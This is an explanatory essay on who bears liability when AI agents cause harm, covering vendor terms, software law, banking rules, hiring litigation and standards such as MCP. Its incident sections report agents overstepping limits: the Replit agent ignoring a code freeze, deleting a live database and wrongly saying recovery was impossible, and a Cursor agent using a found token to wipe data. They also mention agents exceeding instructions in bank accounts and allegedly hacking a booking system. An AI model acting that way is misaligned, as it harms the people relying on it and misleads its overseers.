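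Suppose a firm pays Anysphere $40 a month for each of ten programmers, or $4,800 a year, and an agent deletes records that cost $300,000 to rebuild. Anysphere's terms rule out claims for lost data and require the customer to keep backups, so the firm would probably recover nothing. If a court decided that part of the loss was not lost data, the liability cap would still limit the award to $4,800, or 1.6% of the cost. Proving gross negligence would lift the cap but not the exclusion for lost data.

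Large customers can negotiate their terms and usually keep the results private, so the published terms show only where bargaining starts. New features often come with less protection. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer using a beta service gets no indemnity and can recover at most $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less.

Anysphere also forbids customers from sending it data that special laws protect, including medical records and payment-card details. A customer who breaks this rule loses the cap on its own liability. Unless the customer negotiates different terms, the standard coding contract therefore keeps the product away from medical and banking records rather than spreading to those fields.

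### A review clause from before agents

OpenAI's (2023) business terms, published that August, required customers to evaluate output for accuracy and fitness, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". At the time, the output was mostly text on a screen. Anthropic's terms now contain a similar duty. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, which cover the coding agent Devin, also contain one, in wording almost identical to Anthropic's.

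Clauses can spread through contractual requirements as well as copying. Anthropic's terms, for example, require a business that builds on Claude to warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. When each contract in a chain of suppliers requires the next one to repeat a clause like this, the clause can spread without any judge finding it persuasive.

Anthropic requires customers to evaluate outputs "before using or sharing Outputs". That requires time between receiving an answer and acting on it, but an agent that writes a command and runs it leaves none. Anysphere covers this case in a separate clause on code that runs without manual confirmation. Customers who turn the feature on take all the risks, including outages and data loss, and must arrange their own safeguards, testing and monitoring.

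The same clause appears in Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for individuals, which cap users' claims at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. According to Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, the wording that makes users bear all the risks of the AI's suggestions dates from June 2025. Programmers can also end up on consumer terms at work without noticing. For example, Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code, its coding agent, when someone uses it through a Free, Pro or Max plan.

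The rule now applies beyond coding. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for whatever its agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and require them to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify its output.

The assumption that the customer can easily catch mistakes and undo them seems to come from software, but other parts of these rules are older than AI coding. Making the user answer for a tool is an old idea, and drafters had book orders in mind when they wrote it into the 1999 statute on electronic contracts. Doctors had to use their own judgment long before AI.

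### Why software makers rarely paid

In December 1993 the construction company M.A. Mortenson used a Timberline Software program to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. It won the job, then found that a bug had made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline had known about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 Washington's Supreme Court still enforced the licence that came with the software, which limited Mortenson's remedy to the price it had paid for the program.

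The court relied on the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that American states adopted mainly in the 1950s and 1960s. Its drafters were thinking of goods such as grain and machinery, but courts commonly applied it to packaged software. The code lets a seller disclaim unwritten promises of quality with words like "as is", which all three AI suppliers now use. It also lets the parties limit damages unless the limit is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Limits are presumed unconscionable for bodily injury from consumer goods but not for commercial losses.

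A customer who has lost only money usually cannot avoid the contract by suing for negligence. American lawyers call this the economic loss rule. In 1986 the US Supreme Court applied it to supertankers whose turbines had failed, holding that a manufacturer dealing with other businesses has no duty in negligence or strict liability to stop a product from damaging itself. The Court reasoned that the buyers could have bargained for a better warranty. Courts also worried that a single defect could lead to an endless chain of financial claims.

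Both arguments make sense for two companies negotiating over a turbine, but they are weaker when a small firm clicks "accept" on terms it cannot change. Still, when early commercial software failed, the losses were mostly financial, so judges had little reason to look for an exception. Even cases in which faulty software injured people did not necessarily set legal precedents. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and the resulting lawsuits ended in settlements.

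This protection is now less secure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta claimed losses of over $500 million, far above any contractual cap. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with a claim for gross negligence, meaning a failure to take even slight care.

The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and suppliers cannot use a contract to avoid it. But it compensates people for destroyed data only if they did not use the data professionally, so a company whose coding agent wipes its sales records will still depend on its contract for compensation.

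### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who is not a programmer, spent several days building an application on Replit, a service that writes and hosts programs. He had told Replit's agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried the restore function and it worked.

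The agent also wrote an apology saying it had panicked. Many news reports repeated this, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. A better explanation is that Lemkin had declared the freeze only in a chat message, and the agent still had permission to alter the live database.

The data survived, so the loss amounted to wasted time, and Lemkin bore most of it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised a refund. Within days the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also promised an easier way to restore backups and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

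Professional programmers had kept development separate from live systems for decades, so a contract that left safeguards to the customer suited them reasonably well. But Replit was selling to people who had never heard of this practice. Customers' responsibility for safeguards had spread to a new group of users within software development before anyone applied the same arrangement in a bank or hospital.

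Replit fixed its product much faster than a court could have ordered it to, but other companies did not have to make the same changes. In April 2026 Jer Crane, whose company makes software for car-rental firms, reported that a Cursor agent had deleted its live database and recent backups in nine seconds. The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to the company that hosted the data. The host later recovered the data, but in the meantime the rental firms, which had never agreed to Cursor's terms, had no booking records for customers at the counter.

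### How closely people check

Coding agents usually ask before doing something risky. A prompt shows the command, and the user can allow it once, allow all similar commands or refuse. Users can also turn off most prompts, and Anysphere's extra clause applies when they do.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of the permission prompts they saw. Users may have read the prompts carefully and found most of the commands harmless, or they may have approved them without reading. To find out which, a researcher would have to mix harmful commands in with the ordinary ones and count how many users refused them.

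Time pressure makes the second explanation plausible. Someone who spends ten seconds on each of 150 approval prompts in a day loses 25 minutes and nearly always approves the request. That makes it easy to approve the next one without checking it carefully.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This may be better supervision, as Anthropic suggests, but only if users do watch the work.

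Programmers can catch mistakes by reviewing code before adding it to a shared project. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers that the company Sonar published in January 2026, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from such results, and respondents may have defined "checking" differently. Still, the contracts make customers responsible for checking the code, and about half of these programmers said they did not always do so.

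Suppliers are replacing some permission prompts with technical limits. Anthropic found that its staff saw 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code ran in a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites an agent can reach. It has also built a mode in which a second model screens commands and blocks those that look dangerous. In a small test, the screening missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

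A judge deciding what reasonable care requires can consider an industry's normal practice but need not accept it as the standard. In 1932 an American appeals court held that tugboats without working radios were unseaworthy, although few tug companies supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company sued over an unread approval prompt could therefore lose even if it showed that everyone approves prompts without reading them.

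### The human who signs

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and change, have made the clearest rules about responsibility for AI-written code. Anyone who submits code to Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, must add a line beginning "Signed-off-by" with their name to certify a short statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin.

Linux developers introduced that statement in 2004 as a rule about copyright. The software company SCO had sued IBM the year before, claiming that IBM had put SCO's code into Linux, and the developers wanted a record of who had vouched for each contribution.

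Under the Linux kernel's policy on AI assistants, an agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line to a patch, because only a human can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review the code, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool. Linux developers adopted the sign-off twenty years ago as a defence against copyright suits, and it is now their main way of making a person answerable for an agent's work.

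QEMU, an open-source program that emulates computer hardware, uses the same certificate, but its developers drew the opposite conclusion from it. In June 2025 they decided to refuse AI-generated code because contributors could not be sure where such code came from and so could not honestly sign the certificate.

Maintainers, who decide what goes into the program, use the signature to see whom to ask about a bug and whom to stop trusting. Signing doesn't oblige anyone to pay, because the Linux licence disclaims all warranties. If a hospital copied the practice and had a doctor sign for an agent's work, the signature could lead to a malpractice suit.

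Maintainers also have limited time to review contributions that other people sign. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 after receiving too many poor ones, many of them AI-generated. A rule that a human must check everything can fail because agents produce work faster than people can read it.

### A protocol from the programmer's desk

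A coding agent needs access to files, databases and lists of bugs. Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connector for each pairing of AI application and tool. Five applications and twenty tools could require 100 connectors. If they all follow one protocol, each application and tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 25 implementations.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, in November 2024. Its designers took inspiration from a protocol that Microsoft published in 2016 to let any code editor work with any programming language. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft soon supported it too. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up within the Linux Foundation. By then developers had published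 more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. The new foundation took over MCP's funding and legal ownership, while the existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions.

MCP's early design suited a programmer working at their own computer. A typical server ran on the same machine as the AI application, had the same access as the programmer and read passwords from local settings, so it didn't need to check who was calling. The first version had no standard way for a server elsewhere on the internet to make that check.

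The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, added an authorisation framework in March 2025. Support for it is optional, and it uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give one service limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. An OAuth token can show that a person authorised an application, but not necessarily which agent acted or whether the person knew about a particular action. A programmer can usually work that out, but a bank may not be able to when a customer denies having ordered a transfer.

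The specification recommends, but does not require, that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. The protocol cannot enforce this, because the AI application decides whether to ask the user for approval. A tool's author can label it as destructive or read-only, but the label is only a hint, and a malicious author can make it false.

MCP's logging also comes from systems administration. A server can send messages at eight severity levels, from "debug" to "emergency", which help engineers find out why something broke. The specification recommends that applications keep a record of tool use for audits. It doesn't define what the record must contain or how long to keep it, though both would matter to an investigator looking into a disputed payment or a wrong prescription.

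A bank can still add stricter controls. The maintainers chose to leave such matters to the applications. But a company might mistake support for the protocol for a security check.

### What NIST has produced

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) lists the initiative's concerns as identity, security and whether agents from different suppliers can work together. NIST's standards for companies are generally voluntary, but agencies and customers can make them compulsory by writing them into rules and contracts.

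NIST's early work consisted mostly of questions. It asked companies which security risks were unique to agents and which defences worked. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do. The software vendor Aguardic notes that the centre was exploring how to extend existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives programs in a data centre verifiable identities. The paper also listed MCP among the standards the centre might use and gave software development as an example.

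NIST staff have since written a series of articles on the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) gave principles for building one. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments due by 18 December. The draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary.

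NIST is therefore building on what software engineers already use. This is partly path dependence and partly good sense, since OAuth has been attacked and repaired for years and a new standard would not have been. NIST also looked beyond software early on. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST planned sessions to hear from finance, health care and education about their difficulties with agents. Those sectors at least had an opportunity to object before the standards were final, unlike people hit by cars in the period when courts were deciding cases about frightened horses.

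### Are protocols easier to change than statutes?

Early mistakes in technical standards arguably matter less than early mistakes in law, because standards can be revised faster. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) published four versions between November 2024 and November 2025, and added a way to check identity within the first five months. Congress, by contrast, has not changed the central sentence of Section 230 in thirty years.

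Unlike a new statute, a new version of a protocol binds only those who install it, so the old version can remain in use. In autumn 2025 the security company Astrix examined about 5,200 MCP servers and found that 53% relied on passwords or keys that seldom change, while 8.5% used OAuth. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because servers on a programmer's own machine are not supposed to use OAuth, but many servers clearly still followed the practices of the first version.

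Contracts are quicker to change than human review or technical standards, but mostly for the vendor. Anthropic can amend its standard terms on thirty days' notice. A customer that dislikes the change can leave, but leaving gets harder once its staff and software depend on the product.

Email shows how long an early assumption can last in a protocol. The 1982 standard for sending messages did not verify the sender, which was tolerable when the network connected a small community of researchers. Engineers later designed several ways to check, but senders could ignore them, and forged messages remained common. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring these checks from anyone sending bulk mail to their users. The few companies whose applications connect to most MCP servers could do the same by refusing servers that lack proper identity checks, though this would cut their customers off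 from tools they already use.

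## How rules for AI agents reach other sectors

The use of AI agents in customer service and coding has so far produced a few rulings, a standard contract and the practice of asking a person to approve risky steps. How well these suit another sector depends on who gets hurt there and how badly. The table describes a typical dispute in each of five sectors.

| | Does the harmed person have a contract with the deployer? | Is the loss only financial? | Can it be undone? | Does a human check first? | How expert is the user? |
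|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Usually | Usually | Yes, with a refund | Rarely | Not expert |
| Coding | The deployer is usually the one harmed | Mostly | Often, from backups | Often, but not always carefully | Expert, though less so lately |
| Payments | The account holder often deploys the agent | Mostly | Sometimes, if the money can be traced | It varies | Not expert |
| Hiring | Rarely | No | Rarely, once someone else has the job | Often only for the shortlist | Recruiters are, applicants are not |
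| Medicine | Usually has some relationship with the clinic | No | Often not | Usually | Clinicians are, patients are not |

Payments look most like the early uses, so a rule from customer service or coding might work reasonably well there. Hiring looks least like them, because the applicant has signed nothing with the employer, cannot recover the lost opportunity and may never learn that software made the choice. Coding's rules are a riskier fit for medicine than the shared expert users and human checks suggest, because harm to a patient cannot be undone by restoring a backup.

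### One statute for every sector

In 2025 California passed AB 316, which applies to AI in any sector. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the statute took effect on 1 January 2026. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm.

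Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent cancels a scan, and doctors find the patient's tumour three months late. The hospital can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. It can argue that it tested and supervised the agent with reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the delay made no difference to the patient's health. The patient still has to prove a case under ordinary negligence or malpractice law.

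AB 316 therefore extends a modest lesson from customer service to every sector. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada made an argument close to the one AB 316 bars, and lost even though no statute barred it. The German clinic whose chatbot invented specialist titles also lost. AB 316 leaves open the harder question of who is liable among the developer, a company that modified the system and a company that used it. None of them can use the barred argument, but each can still blame the other two.

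By contrast, a company's duties under the EU's AI Act depend on what it uses the system for. In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Hennis (2026) points to Article 25, under which a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the duties of the company that built it. The Act treats most software for screening job applicants as high-risk. An employer that used a general customer-service agent to screen applicants could therefore acquire new obligations, though the EU has delayed these until December 2027. A rule like this makes it harder for assumptions from a technology's early uses to carry over to more dangerous ones.

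### Regulators who say the old law applies

Regulators can spread a rule by announcing how they interpret the law they already enforce, without making a new rule. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) on 30 October 2026, describes how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The DRCF brings together the UK's regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications.

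One of the four, the Information Commission's Office, had already said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that the office conceded in the same announcement that current ways of training AI models are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, a problem it was raising with the government. It also asked for evidence to help it write a statutory code on agents.

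The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) followed in late November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A regulated firm's obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that technology companies may also fall under financial regulation once their agents can arrange borrowing, make payments or invest for consumers.

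Rules can also spread in the other direction, from an existing sector to AI agents. When a developer's general-purpose agent starts arranging loans, the developer may have to follow the lending rules, regardless of how its terms of service assign responsibility for the agent's work.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would resist describing AI agents as actors that "break loose", according to Hennis's account of Reuters' report. He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the records showed that the systems had been following instructions.

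These conference remarks are not binding, and they are easier to apply to some failures than others. An agent told to clear a backlog of complaints might close them all unread. It would have followed its instruction, but "whoever gave the instruction" could mean the manager who typed it, the company that set the agent's permissions or the developer that trained it to read instructions that way. Hennis would divide the blame by control, so that the developer is responsible for the design and the deployer for the task and the access it granted. That seems sensible, but courts will find it hard to apply when a vague instruction and a poor design both contributed to the failure.

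Ferguson calls agents tools, while the DRCF's paper on the future of agents describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on a user's behalf. The British and American regulators still agree that an agent's autonomy does not excuse the people and companies behind it. *Moffatt* reached the same conclusion, but there is little sign that the regulators took it from that case. The drafters of the 1999 statute on electronic contracts had already taken the same view of software that ordered car parts.

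### What insurers will cover

An insurer can impose the same rule on a bank, a clinic and a shop at once by writing it into their policies. In the early 2020s, after ransomware attacks had become expensive, cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. Hospitals and schools adopted it without a legislature having to set a common standard, partly because they could not otherwise get affordable cover.

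For AI, the most visible early change has been new exclusions in insurance policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, began offering insurers optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional firms. A company whose policy has this exclusion might have to pay for its own legal defence even if the AI had only drafted an email.

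An insurance exclusion for AI treats all sectors alike. A florist whose chatbot misquotes a price and a clinic whose chatbot misquotes a dose both lose their cover, although the clinic's claim could be thousands of times larger. If insurers adopt these exclusions widely, companies will have to buy separate cover for AI, and the firms selling it will decide which precautions to require.

Some of that cover is already on sale, and its terms show signs of the setting they were first written for. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell to 85% from the 95% measured when it was assessed. It might not pay if accuracy stayed at 95%, even if one mistake cost a customer a great deal. An error rate is a natural measure for a chatbot that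 answers thousands of similar questions, but it would be a poor one for an agent that makes a few large transfers a year.

Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a published standard for agents and tests of whether agents meet it. A customer-service company whose agent passes can show the certificate to its clients, and a supplier to a bank could do the same. This is probably the most likely way for insurance to spread early rules, because insurers price new risks from past claims, and most of those claims will come from the earliest agents. This is still a prediction, as cyber insurers asked for multi-factor authentication after years of losses, and insurers do not yet have a comparable record for agents.

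### When an agent buys the wrong thing

American law limited consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic payments long before AI agents existed. Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when cash machines were spreading, and regulators implemented it through Regulation E. Consumers who report a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss owe at most $50 of what a thief takes. If they wait longer, the limit is generally $500. They can lose more only if they leave a theft unreported for over 60 days after it appears on a statement.

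The protection covers transfers that someone else makes without the customer's authority, except when the customer has given that person the card or code. The official commentary on the rule gives the example of a family member or co-worker. If you lend your brother your card to withdraw $50 and he takes $400, you bear the whole loss unless you had already told the bank that he was no longer allowed to use it.

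Suppose a customer gives an AI agent the login to a current account and asks it to buy a $40 water filter. The agent instead buys a $400 ice maker from a shop that doesn't accept returns. The table compares this purchase with other ways of losing $400, assuming the customer reports each problem the next day.

| How the customer loses $400 | Likely treatment under Regulation E | Most the customer can lose |
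|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card and spends it | Unauthorised | $50 |
| The agent buys the wrong item | Authorised, because the customer handed over the login | $400 |
| The agent buys it after the customer has told the bank to shut it out | Unauthorised | Nothing |
| A hacker steals the login from the agent's supplier and spends it | Probably unauthorised, since the customer gave the hacker nothing | $50 |

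The customer pays for the ice maker whether a court treats the agent as the customer's tool or its supplier as someone the customer lent a key to. The customer could try to recover the money from the supplier, but the supplier's terms probably cap what it owes. The cash card of the 1970s is therefore the early use that matters most to this dispute. The exception may no longer make sense, because people choose which relative to trust with a card and know something about that person, but few can judge whether an agent will confuse two products.

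Banks have rewritten their terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that, from 24 November, requests sent through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the agreement itself is firmer and deems such instructions authorised "without further verification". *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi's new terms hold customers responsible even if their agent is hacked. PNC and Citizens have also changed their terms.

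These clauses may affect consumers less than they appear to. If an agent makes a mistake, Regulation E already puts the loss on the customer. If a hacker takes over the agent, Citi's clause would change who bears the loss, but it may be unenforceable because the 1978 statute forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. A customer who reads the clause might still believe it and never complain. Small businesses are more exposed because the statute protects only consumer accounts.

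The clauses resemble the coding contracts in which customers accept the risks of whatever an agent does, but banks had a closer model of their own. Wells Fargo's notice also holds customers responsible for the actions of anyone they let into their accounts. The bank appears to have extended that rule to software rather than borrowed from the coding contracts. Other banks adopted the wording within weeks, much faster than legal doctrine usually spreads between courts.

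### Why banks shut agents out

Most large banks would prefer that outside agents not log in at all. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Schwab all restricted them between mid-October and 26 October 2026, according to *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026). The news site Axios reported that banks had found agents inside customers' accounts and that some of the agents had gone beyond their instructions. Beliūnas cautions that nobody had verified the most alarming of these claims, and that the blocks began before Axios published its story.

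*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America wants to settle who is liable for payments an AI authorises before it opens accounts to agents. The bank also wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and worries that customers may be unable to trace funds an agent has moved. Citi still lets customers share read-only information with some outside services, so an agent could see a balance without being able to spend it.

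Albu also reports a commercial reason for the restriction. Banks have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into accounts that pay more. A customer with $20,000 in a savings account paying 0.01% earns $2 a year, but would earn $800 at 4%. An agent that checked rates every morning would deprive the bank of cheap funding for as long as it ran. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that several of these banks are meanwhile building their own assistants. The safety argument is still good, because a shared password gives an agent far more power than most tasks need. But the banks are poorly placed to judge how long the restriction should last, because they benefit from it.

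A lawsuit over a shopping agent may affect whether banks can block their customers' AI agents. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against a Perplexity shopping agent that had been logging into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. The court found that the customers' permission was not enough because Amazon had not given its own. PYMNTS reported in June that the case was before the federal appeals court for the western states. If the ruling survives there, a bank could cite it to block an agent that its customer had authorized. This would be a clear example of a rule made for one early use of agents reaching another sector. The 1978 statute does not settle the question of access to accounts.

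Disputes over who bears the losses from AI agents have only started. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting liability to customers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

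### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

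Workday replied that it only sold software and that its customers did the hiring. A similar argument usually succeeds under the coding contracts, because the customer has agreed to judge the output. Mobley had made no such agreement, and federal employment law has its own definition of who is responsible. Since 1964, the main statute against job discrimination has defined "employer" to include the employer's agents.

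On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let the case continue on that basis. "Agent" here has its old legal meaning of someone given a task by another person, and the alleged agent was Workday as a company. Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly given Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants as its user directs would be different, because its maker takes no part in the decision. She rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

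In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate, and neither binds other courts.

Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley* alongside *Moffatt* as authority on who is responsible for an automated system, but the two cases concern different companies. In *Moffatt*, the business that deployed the chatbot paid, and nobody asked about its supplier. In *Mobley*, the supplier is the defendant, under a rule that did not come from chatbot cases. California's highest court had reached a similar result under state discrimination law in 2023, in a case that did not involve AI, about a medical company that asked job applicants intrusive health questions.

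Human review of each output, the preferred safeguard in coding, also works less well in hiring. A programmer can often tell that a line of code is wrong by reading it, but some discrimination shows up only in the totals. Suppose a screening tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women. The women's rate of 18% is 0.6 times the men's rate of 30%. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination. Yet a recruiter who reviewed the 820 rejected women one at a time might find each decision defensible.

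According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the four British regulators in the DRCF also said in their paper on the future of agents that human involvement in decisions with legal or other significant consequences should be real and not a rubber stamp. Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, so an employer using agents in hiring would have to show that its recruiters look more closely than those users do.

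### A doctor's review that came before agents

In medicine, human review already has a legal definition that did not come from coding. In 2016 Congress exempted some software from regulation as a medical device if it only advises clinicians. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A program that suggests a lower dose and shows the kidney test behind the suggestion could qualify, but an agent that changes the dose in the patient's record by itself almost certainly could not, because it does more than make a recommendation to a professional.

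OpenAI's rule that clinicians must always verify the output of its healthcare product adds to duties they already had. If a doctor approves a wrong dose without reading it, the patient's lawyer will ask what a competent doctor would have done. The supplier's contract may matter afterwards, when the clinic and the supplier argue over who pays the damages.

### Why sector law does more of the work

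In sectors with detailed rules about who pays, those rules have mostly settled the matter so far. Workday was sued under a 1964 statute, and a 1978 statute will probably determine who pays for the ice maker. The early rulings on agents add the premise that a company cannot blame its software, but both statutes could have been applied without it.

Older sector rules were also shaped by the first uses of the technologies they govern. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic fund transfers, fits an AI agent poorly, even if the agent is compared to a relative using a borrowed card. Sector law can therefore protect people from a bad rule made for chatbots but still hold them to one made for cash machines.

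Early practice has more influence where a sector's law is vague or doesn't address the question. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that care which seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are established, and most of the companies now setting those standards use agents to answer customers and write software. The terms on which agents may access an account are also unsettled, and Amazon's case or the banks' own policies could decide them before any legislature does.

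Public services may be the sector most exposed to rules made for commerce. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, argues that the rules for agents that deal with government on citizens' behalf should not become "a subset of those that emerge for agentic commerce". He notes that UK regulators concentrate on consumers and that no senior figure in government had published a position on agents using public services. A shopper whose agent fills in a form wrongly can return the goods, but a disability benefit claimant whose agent makes the same mistake may go months without income and has no other government to apply to.

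## Harm by AI agents to people outside any contract

An AI agent may harm people who never chose to use it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that agents had reached other companies' systems during testing, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

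Early uses of AI agents have produced few rules for outsiders, people who have no contract with the agent's developer or deployer. *Moffatt* rested on the airline's relationship with its own customer, and the coding contracts divide losses between a supplier and a business that accepted its terms. In the United States, an outsider who is harmed usually has to sue for negligence.

### A claim, step by step

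Suppose a marketing firm tells its agent to win more bookings for a client's restaurant. The agent gets into a rival restaurant's account on a booking site and cancels 200 tables. At $60 a table, the rival's owner loses $12,000.

Before suing, the owner has to find out whose agent it was, and the cancelled bookings may not show that. The developer may not know either. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for one of the 2026 incidents, according to Reuters reporting cited in Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026).

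The owner must then show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. This would be fairly easy if the agent had tampered with her freezers and given her customers food poisoning, because courts generally expect people to avoid carelessly injuring strangers. Purely financial losses are much harder to recover. When a gas well near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months from October 2015, local businesses lost trade as residents moved out. California's highest court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence, partly because it saw no sensible place to stop such claims. That concern is weaker here because the agent harmed one identifiable restaurant, but the owner would still be asking for an exception to the general rule against recovering purely financial losses.

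The next step is breach, a failure to take reasonable care. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test named after Judge Learned Hand. Say a screening tool costs the developer $50,000 a year and would cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 2% to 0.5%. If a break-in does $2 million of damage on average, the tool prevents

(0.02 − 0.005) × $2,000,000 = $30,000

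of expected harm a year, so the developer can reasonably do without it. If the average damage is $5 million, the tool prevents $75,000, and leaving it out is negligent. In the first case the victims bear their own losses, even though the agent did something that would be a crime for a person.

The owner is unlikely to have any of these numbers. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) somewhat overstates the problem when it argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden if a few developers' laboratories hold the evidence. American courts can make a defendant hand over internal records, but generally only after a case survives its first challenges, and an expert to interpret the records could cost more than the owner lost. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

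Foreseeability is probably the easiest step to prove against a large developer. After the disclosures of 2026, it could hardly argue that nobody had imagined an agent entering a stranger's account. The marketing firm might still make that argument, especially if its supplier never mentioned the danger.

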